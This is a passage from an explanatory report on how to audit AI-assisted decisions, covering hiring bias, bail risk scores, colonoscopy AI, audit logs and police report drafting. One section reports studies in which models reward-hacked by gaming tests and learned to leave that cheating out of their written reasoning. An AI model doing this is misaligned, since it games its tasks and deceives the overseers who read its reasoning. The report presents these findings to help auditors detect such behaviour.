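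Auditors can measure unequal treatment without knowing who would have been good at the job. The simplest method is to compare selection rates. If software recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 150 of 1,000 older ones, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the older group's rate is 75% of the younger group's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large with 1,000 people in each group, but it easily could with 100.

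New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits of this kind by sex and race, though not by age. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

A difference in selection rates doesn't show why the groups fared differently. The older applicants in the example may have had fewer of the required qualifications, or the software may have penalised them for graduating long ago. A tester can separate these explanations with matched applications. The tester writes fictitious résumés with the same qualifications, varies only a detail that signals the applicant's group, such as the name, and compares the responses. Researchers used this method on human recruiters long before AI, and testers don't need the employer's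 cooperation.

Software is even easier to test this way. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which An and colleagues had leading language models score résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

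Gaps of that size matter across millions of applications, but a small test will miss them. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 50% and 52% needs roughly 10,000 résumés in each group. Sending that many fictitious applications to real employers would waste a lot of recruiters' time, whereas running them through a copy of the software takes little effort.

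Testing the software alone doesn't show whether recruiters correct its bias or follow it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI systems. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the advice favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. They were not making real hires, so the effect may be smaller in an actual company.

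A name on a matched application can signal social class as well as race, so a tester may attribute a difference in results to the wrong cause. Fictitious applicants also can't attend interviews, so the method can't be used to test later stages of hiring.

Both methods also cover only people who applied. In a field experiment by Avery and other economists, using AI to assess applicants narrowed the gap between men and women in how many finished their applications, apparently because women expected less bias from AI than from people. An audit that counted only finished applications would have missed this effect. The economists also found that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women.

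Comparing the software's results with those of human screeners is a better check than inspecting its weights. Cowgill points out that an algorithm can mark applicants down for inexperience and still help inexperienced people, if human screeners would have marked them down even more. In his experiment, the weights often implied the opposite of the algorithm's actual effect on a group.

### What Mobley v. Workday has revealed

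A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that an outside auditor would not see. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruiting software to other companies. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through that software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers decide whom to reject.

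The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). She let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. He must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The central question is whether the software treated groups differently, not whether Mobley would have done any of the jobs well.

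The case has shown that one of the software's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". According to the plaintiffs, a Workday witness testified that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers.

These totals help to show why a long run of rejections is weak evidence. They average about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. But at the company that Li and colleagues studied, only 1.1% of applications led to an offer. At that rate, about one person in three would get no offer from 100 applications. Mobley's rejections are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about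 the software without knowing how competitive the jobs were and how well he fitted them.

The most useful data have been much harder to obtain. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that legal privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that other companies set up their bias testing in the same way. If companies do, outsiders may be unable to see evidence of bias that the companies have already found.

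The magistrate judge also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contracts say that the customers own this data (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). But some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs won access to reports on Workday's workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

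The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly to blame for the gaps. In a January 2026 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California described evidence strongly suggesting that the lawyers had neglected the search for documents for seven months.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to split them up so that each would have to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people at all. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused any disparity, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

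Judge Rita Lin has allowed other claims in the case to proceed under California law and a federal ban on disability discrimination, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. At a hearing on 9 March 2027, the court will consider whether applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet decided whether the software put anyone at a disadvantage.

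One of Workday's arguments is that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is close to a proper test, but the reports come from people who joined the lawsuit because they hadn't been hired, so the two groups of employers were bound to look alike.

A better test would use all the applicants to each employer and compare how often older and younger people reached an interview before and after the employer switched the feature on. It would also look for the same change at employers that never used the feature. An auditor would need each applicant's age, label, application date and outcome in one place. California now requires employers to keep such data for four years, but the age claim goes back to September 2020, so some of the earliest records may already be gone.

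## Finding out whether the AI's advice changed the decision

Even if the court obtained every label that Workday's software produced and every decision that employers made, those records alone would not show that anyone lost a job because of a label. A recruiter who rejected an applicant labelled "low" might have done the same after reading the résumé. Similarly, the exonerees might have been convicted even without the invalid forensic testimony at their trials.

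To show that advice changed a decision, an auditor needs to know what the same person would have decided about the same case without the advice. That counterfactual decision was never made, so the auditor has to find a substitute for it. There are four main ways to do so.

| Method | Substitute for the missing decision | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before showing the advice | The person's own first answer | Extra time on every case | The first answer may be careless, and a second look can change it without any advice |
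| Withhold the advice at random | Decisions on similar cases without advice | Some people miss advice that might have helped them | It gives the net effect on a group, not the effect on any one case |
| Run the system silently | Decisions by people who couldn't see the advice | Little, apart from the delay before anyone can use the system | It doesn't show how people respond to the advice |
| Compare periods or sites | Decisions from before the system arrived, or from places without it | Little, if good records exist | Anything else that differed may explain the result |

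### What the final decisions hide

Suppose doctors read 1,000 scans and answer yes or no for each, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. Later tests establish the correct answer for every scan.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 800 | 30 | 830 |
| Wrong before advice | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 83% to 88%, so the hospital has good reason to keep the software. But in 30 of the 120 final errors, the doctor had the right answer before seeing the advice.

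An auditor who had only the final decisions would see only the bottom row of the table. They couldn't distinguish the 80 corrected answers from the 800 that were right all along, or the 30 that changed from right to wrong from the 90 that were wrong from the start, so they couldn't tell whether the software had helped. The hospital also wouldn't know which remedy to try. Teaching doctors to question the advice might prevent some of the 30 errors, but it would do little about the 90.

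A record of the advice is of limited help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examines how studies measure over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Suppose the AI's advice was right for 850 of the 1,000 scans, as follows.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 730 | 730 | 0 |
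| Right | Wrong | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 |

An auditor who had the advice and the final answers, but not the first answers, would find 80 errors that matched wrong advice and might blame the software for all of them. In 50 of those cases, the doctor had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the advice did not introduce the error, though it may have made the doctor less likely to reconsider. The 40 errors outside this group are cases of under-reliance.

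The most informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems, used such disagreements to judge whether people relied on the advice appropriately. In the example's 220 disagreements, the doctors accepted correct advice in 80 of 120 cases (67%) and rejected wrong advice in 70 of 100 (70%). An auditor should report both figures, because urging doctors to trust the software more would probably raise the first and lower the second.

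The method works only if people take the first answer seriously. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. Careless first answers make the advice look more helpful than it is. Doctors may also feel committed to an answer they have recorded, which would make the advice look less influential than it is in ordinary use.

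Doctors would change some answers on a second look even without advice. To measure this, the hospital can ask for a second answer on a random share of scans without showing the advice. If doctors correct 20 answers per 1,000 without advice and change 10 from right to wrong, the advice accounts for only about 60 of the 80 corrections and 20 of the 30 changes from right to wrong. The software also has to store the first answer before it displays the advice, so that nobody can revise that answer afterwards.

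### Withholding risk scores in Dane County

Asking a judge to rule twice in every case would be hard in a busy court. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead withheld risk scores from a random half of bail hearings, much as the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

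The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A second set of rules turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail.

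From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

The first analyses covered 1,891 people and used only each person's first hearing. The next table is calculated from counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers.

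| | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Judges who saw it followed it three-quarters of the time, but judges who hadn't seen it made the same choice 70% of the time. An auditor who saw only the hearings with scores would miss this comparison and might conclude that the recommendation was very influential.

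The overall use of cash bail would mislead an auditor in the opposite direction, because it barely changed even though the advice affected which defendants faced it. Judges required cash more often where the tool recommended it and less often where it did not, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

To judge whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to somebody who later committed a new offence, and requiring cash bail from somebody who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to work out how its rate differs between the groups, as in the earlier example of loan officers with and without AI advice. If one group has a larger share of people who receive a signature bond and commit no new offence, its rate of needless cash bail is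 lower by the same amount.

For example, in Imai and colleagues' slightly earlier version of the data, with scores withheld, 22.4% of defendants received a signature bond and committed a new offence, and 52.4% received one and did not. With scores shown, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Both kinds of error therefore fell by about one point or less, for a total drop of just under two points. A simple margin of error is about seven points either way, so the drop could easily be chance. A trial of this size could also miss a five-point gain like the one in the worked example.

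Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined calculation and likewise found no significant improvement. The judge also showed no clear skill at choosing when to overrule the tool. Following the tool's recommendation alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. In the version published in 2025, they report that the judge's decisions were preferable if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new offence. At lower values the results were inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model that received the same facts as the tool, was also harsher than the judge.

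The final results, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show that the scores moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. But 28% of defendants with scores available committed a new offence, against 27% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

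The evaluators suggest two reasons. The tool seems to have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. An auditor should therefore ask separately whether the advice changed decisions and whether those changes affected people.

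### What random withholding leaves out

A trial like Dane County's can't identify the defendants whose bail changed because of the scores, or separate corrected decisions from spoiled ones. Suppose the hospital in the worked example had hidden the advice for a random half of its scans instead of recording first answers. It would have found 83% accuracy without advice and 88% with it. Given only those figures, the advice could have introduced none of the remaining errors or all of them.

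Withholding the AI's advice also takes more cases than recording doctors' answers before and after they see it, because withholding compares different scans rather than two answers on the same scan. The hospital would need about 4,600 scans in a withholding trial to measure the gain as precisely as it could with 1,000 scans that doctors answered twice.

The comparison can also misstate how much the scores directly influenced the judge. In Dane County, the prosecution and defence lawyers saw the scores whenever the judge did, so some of the effect may have come through their arguments. A judge who sees scores in half of the hearings may start to weigh the same factors in the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this didn't happen.

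An institution may also not want to keep withholding advice that it believes is useful. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a printout from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results. After that, there were no similar hearings without scores to compare against, so the county could no longer check whether the effect was changing. Withholding the advice from a small random share of cases, such as 5%, would preserve a comparison while still providing the advice in the rest.

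### Running the system silently

In silent running, the software produces advice on real cases, but nobody involved in the decision sees it. Dane County did this in half of its hearings by calculating scores without showing them to the judge. Many institutions could do it for all their cases in the months before launch.

Silent running shows how often the advice differs from what people decide without it. In Dane County, the two differed in 30% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the tool recommended cash bail where the judge chose a signature bond. The rate of disagreement limits how many decisions the advice could change. If people and software disagree in only 2% of cases, even following the advice every time would change few decisions. Because the advice is hidden, it also cannot have influenced the decisions, which makes them a fairer test of the software's accuracy.

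Silent running can't show in how many of those disagreements people would side with the software. Dane County could answer that only because its judges had scores in the other half of their hearings. Silent running also creates an ethical problem if the hidden output includes an urgent warning, such as a probable tumour that the doctor missed. A hospital can have someone outside the treating team check such warnings, but it has to mark the cases where that person intervened.

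### Comparing periods and sites

Auditors often arrive after a system is in use, when nobody has recorded people's answers before they saw the advice or withheld the advice in some cases. They may have to compare decisions from before and after the system was introduced, but other things tend to change at the same time. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county then released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county had also changed related policies, and the main evaluation measured the combined effect of all the changes. The county had also used another risk tool before, so the earlier period did not show what judges would do without advice.

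If several sites adopt the system at different times, auditors can use the sites still waiting to see which changes would have happened anyway. This works best when the order of adoption is random. If the worst-performing hospitals go first, they may improve for other reasons.

An auditor can also compare cases just above and just below a cut-off in the software. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for scores of 50 or more out of 100, and judges see only the recommendation. Defendants who score 49 and 50 are nearly alike. If judges require cash from 30% of those just below the cut-off and 42% of those just above it, the recommendation probably changed about 12 decisions in every 100 near the cut-off. The auditor can calculate this from old records if they include the exact scores. The result applies only to defendants near the cut-off, and the method fails if staff can adjust a score to get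 the recommendation they want.

### When the "without AI" baseline goes out of date

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

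| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

AI seems to have raised detection by about three points over examinations done in the same months with the software off. Detection with AI was still about three points lower than in examinations before the software arrived. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The six-point fall in unassisted detection is harder to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

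Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the software and were less attentive without it. If so, some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their control groups included doctors who had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI before.

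The fall in Poland could have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and age strongly affects the chance of an adenoma. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which also affects detection. No one knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so adenomas may have been less common among the later patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

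A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The trial measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the software was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Adjusting for differences between patients and doctors removed almost all of the apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3%.

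The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI use, so a moderate decline remains possible. The studies also used different software, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

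Even if the Polish doctors lost no skill, their figures show that "without AI" can mean two things. An auditor who wants to know whether advice changed a recent decision needs results from current examinations with the software switched off. A hospital that wants to know whether adopting the software improved its care needs results from before it was introduced, adjusted for changes in its patients and methods.

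The hospital should measure doctors' unassisted performance before the launch, because it cannot recreate that baseline once everyone has used the software. It can then withhold the advice from a small random share of cases each year to see whether unassisted performance drifts. Comparing the results with those of doctors elsewhere who have never used the software would help to distinguish lost skill from a change in the patients.

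## Which records to keep so that errors can be found later

A hospital can compare doctors' answers before and after AI advice only if its software saved both at the time. Most other checks also depend on saved records, because an auditor can't recreate what appeared on a doctor's screen three years earlier. An organisation therefore has to choose what to record before it knows which decisions will turn out to be wrong.

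*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage the bank's own underwriters consider unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Many organisations have this information only scattered across development tools, configuration files and email threads.

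### The record, field by field

An organisation can decide whether a field belongs in the record by asking which later check would fail without it. The table lists that check for each field. Its last column shows an example record for a fictitious patient whose doctor read a chest scan with help from LungCheck, an invented program. LungCheck gives a score from 0 to 100 and uses a language model to write a one-line summary. The prompt is the standing instructions that the language model receives with every scan.

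| What to store | Check that fails without it | Fictitious record |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input, including any documents the software looked up | Testing the case again with a better method | Original scan files from 4 March 2026 and the patient's 2024 scan |
| Exact output, and how and when the screen displayed it | Establishing what the doctor saw | Score of 18 in green, with the line "No follow-up suggested", shown at 10:42 |
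| Model version and prompt version | Finding other decisions with the same fault | LungCheck 3.1, prompt 12 |
| Settings | Reproducing the output | Warning appears at scores of 30 or more |
| The person's judgement before and after the advice | Telling whether the advice changed the decision | 10:41: "Small spot, repeat scan in three months". 10:44: "No repeat scan" |
| Final decision and reasons | Judging whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence | No repeat scan. "Probably a scar, and the score is low" |
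| A key that links the case to later outcomes | Comparing the decision with ground truth | Cancer registry number. Biopsy confirmed lung cancer on 19 October 2026 |
| Whether anyone checked the case, and why | Estimating an error rate without a selection effect | Checked on 2 November 2026 because the registry reported a cancer. Not part of a random sample |

An auditor can see from this record that the doctor first made the right choice, saw a reassuring score and changed the answer within three minutes. Without the 10:41 entry, the doctor would appear to have missed the cancer unaided. The doctor might have had second thoughts anyway, but cited the score in the written reason, which makes it a more likely cause.

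The display matters because a score of 18 in green may reassure a doctor more than the same score in black. The hospital should also create a record when it withholds the advice or the software fails, and note which happened, since those cases show what doctors decide without the advice.

Some information belongs to a software version rather than to a patient, so the hospital can store it once. Ojewale and colleagues would include the test results for each version, the approvals, and any exceptions that managers granted.

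The identifier that links each record to its case is easy to overlook. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' use of other software, but nobody could trace those log entries to the applicants' cases. The remedy was to attach the same identifier to every step of a case.

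An internal audit of the same system found that the agents were consulting an out-of-date policy, and so were demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The fault was in a document that the model looked up, so a record of the model version could not have revealed it. The record of the raw input therefore has to include the version of each document the model looks up.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

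Police in the United States have used Draft One, a system that kept no copy of its own output. The system, sold by Taser maker Axon, drafts a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and files the result.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One using police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the draft disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its evidence on this point is Axon's own description.

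Suppose an AI-drafted police report says that a man made a threatening gesture, but the video shows no gesture. Either the model invented it and may make similar errors in thousands of other reports, or the officer added it, which may be a lie that calls for discipline. An auditor can't tell which happened without the model's first draft.

Another Axon manager argued that officers who type their own reports don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. For an audit, EFF's argument is stronger, because the draft is the AI's advice and the filed report is the officer's decision.

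Some departments couldn't find the reports that needed checking. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required each report to disclose the software's use and could search for the words "draft one". When police in Frederick, Colorado, asked for help with a records request, an Axon representative first said no filter existed, then exported a list from the company's internal tracking.

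Axon has since fixed part of the problem. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, a department can now produce a report of Draft One use across all its officers. The guide also describes a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The feature would let departments comply with laws such as California's SB 524 (Gov1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*).

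The new feature still leaves gaps. It is available only in the United States and is off unless a department turns it on. Officers can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes the draft. The log shows that an officer did so, but the system doesn't store the words. If the saved draft includes a gesture that nobody described on the audio, the model may have invented it or taken it from the officer's unsaved notes.

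Comparing the saved draft with the filed report shows how much the officer changed, but not how carefully they read the draft. A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by rearranging sentences without checking any facts.

The settings can affect a draft as much as the model does. Axon also offers a version of Draft One customised with a department's own rules, so two departments could get different drafts from the same recording. The log entries listed in the guide identify the officer and the recording but not the model version. An auditor would need the version to find other reports with the same fault.

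Departments can also lose the drafts they save. In one of Axon's record systems, expunging a report deletes its drafts. This could remove drafts from cases in which charges collapsed, just as expungement hides wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Departments can choose to delete drafts along with the recordings, even though the filed report may have to be kept longer.

### Keeping raw material for future tests

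Nobody can know which tests will exist in 20 years, so it is safest to keep the original material rather than a summary. Virginia could run DNA tests because Mary Jane Burton had taped the swabs into her files instead of keeping only her written blood-group results.

The same has happened with hair evidence. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) includes cases in which laboratories later tested hairs for mitochondrial DNA and excluded the defendant as the source. The laboratories could not have done this with only an examiner's notes.

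The raw material for Draft One is the recording. Axon warns that its automatic transcripts can contain misheard words. A department that kept the transcript but deleted the audio could not later use better transcription software to find those mistakes.

The organisation should also keep evidence that the software never used. EFF reports that Draft One worked only from the spoken words, so its input could not show whether a man made a threatening gesture, though the video might. For each type of decision, the organisation can list the facts most likely to be disputed and keep whatever original material could settle them.

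### Keeping the old model runnable

In 1982, FBI hair examiner Michael Malone gave key testimony against Donald Gates, who was exonerated in 2009. About three decades after the trial, lawyers in Gates's lawsuit could still question Malone under oath. Nobody can ask an AI model new questions once its developer has shut it down and no working copy remains.

A working copy of the old version of the AI system lets the auditor make three more checks. They can rerun the original case to see whether the logged output is plausible for that version. They can change one detail, such as an applicant's age, and see whether the advice changes. They can also run the old version on other cases whose ground truth is now known.

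A language model may write something different each time, so one rerun proves little. To investigate the threatening gesture, an auditor could generate 100 new drafts from the same recording. If 40 of them mention a gesture, the model is a likely source. If none do, then by the rule of three the model probably mentions a gesture in less than about 3% of drafts, and the officer is the more likely source. This comparison works only if the auditor can reproduce everything the model received, including any notes the officer typed.

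An organisation that has its own copy of the model can archive it with the software needed to run it, the prompts and the reference documents. It should test the archive from time to time, since old software often fails on new computers. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no copy to archive, so they need a contract requiring the developer to keep each version available.

If the developer refuses, the customer can run a large set of test cases before the model is shut down and save the answers. An employer might include pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's age or sex. The saved answers are less useful than the model itself because they cover only the questions that somebody thought of in time.

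### Why written reasoning isn't proof

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An organisation should save this text where it can, but an auditor can't assume that it gives the real causes of the advice, because the model generates this text too and can leave out something that determined the answer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a measured example, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes a test by storing the expected answers. Google analysed a small training run in which the pressure against such shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

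During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining. In a similar run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

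A model may learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning even if training penalises only its final answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple settings that penalised a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated. The model then stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too.

Both results come from small experiments, and Google's run was not part of any model it released, so the 36.4% is not an estimate for AI products in general. Most of the hacks in that run still appeared in the reasoning at the end. The reasoning text is a useful source of leads, but an auditor can't treat a factor's absence from it as evidence that the factor had no effect.

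A better test is to change the suspected factor and run the model again, as with matched job applications. If the scores change consistently with the applicant's age, age affected the advice, regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

### Making changes to the log detectable

The organisation under audit usually keeps the log, and it may have a reason to alter an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log can't prevent this but can reveal it, usually with a hash chain. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the record produces a different one. In the chain, each fingerprint is calculated from its own record and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier record too.

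In the next table's toy example, each fingerprint is three times the previous one plus the new score, starting from zero. Somebody later lowers the first score from 62 to 50.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after tampering | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 221 | 35 | 185 |
| 3 | 81 | 744 | 81 | 636 |

An auditor who had noted the final 744 would recalculate the chain, get 636 and know that somebody had changed an entry. In this toy version, a forger could hide the change by also altering the second score to 71, which restores the 221. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, make it practically impossible to find a replacement record that restores the old fingerprint.

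The forger could still recalculate every fingerprint after the altered entry to make the new log look consistent, so someone outside the organisation has to hold a recent fingerprint. If a hospital sends its latest fingerprint to a regulator every night, it can't later rewrite the entries that fingerprint covers without risking discovery.

The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) also gives the requester a digitally signed receipt for each decision. A rejected job applicant with such a receipt could later demand that the employer produce the matching record. An auditor can confirm that one record belongs to a sealed batch without reading the rest, which would help if the others were confidential.

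These methods can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, that the organisation recorded every decision, or that the named model produced the output. An organisation might also show different logs to two auditors, or restore an old copy that lacks the latest entries. Beshane points out that detecting either takes an outside witness, or people who compare the fingerprints they have received.

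The software also has to save the record before it shows the advice, because otherwise a crash can erase the record of advice that somebody has already acted on. In Beshane's tests on one computer, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. A judge or doctor wouldn't notice 16 milliseconds, but the lower capacity could be a problem for a service that handles thousands of requests a second.

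To protect privacy, Beshane's log stores fingerprints of the prompts instead of the prompts. An organisation that does this must keep the originals elsewhere, because nobody can reconstruct a scan from its fingerprint. A fingerprint also doesn't hide a value with few possibilities, such as a score from 0 to 100, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the fingerprints of all 101 scores and see which one matches.

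### From one error to others like it

Once an audit has proved one error, good records let the organisation look for others with the same cause. The FBI's review of hair comparisons is the clearest precedent. Gates's exoneration drew attention to the testimony of FBI examiners, and by 2012 three men had been cleared whose convictions relied partly on testimony from three different examiners. The FBI and the Department of Justice agreed to work with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers to look for the same fault in old cases.

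The partners first agreed on what an examiner could properly say. An examiner could say that a hair might have come from the defendant, but not that it must have. Examiners also could not put a probability on the match or cite long experience as if it were a statistic. Reviewers tested the rules on 12 transcripts before applying them more widely.

They then narrowed the list to cases in which the hair evidence pointed to the defendant, the court convicted, and nobody had done a DNA test. Cole and colleagues report the totals as of 2018.

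| Stage of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| FBI cases that involved hair comparison | 23,557 |
| Cases that met the criteria | 3,499 |
| Transcripts and laboratory reports reviewed | 2,213 |
| Transcripts with erroneous statements | 450 of 484 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports with erroneous statements | 856 of 1,729 (50%) |

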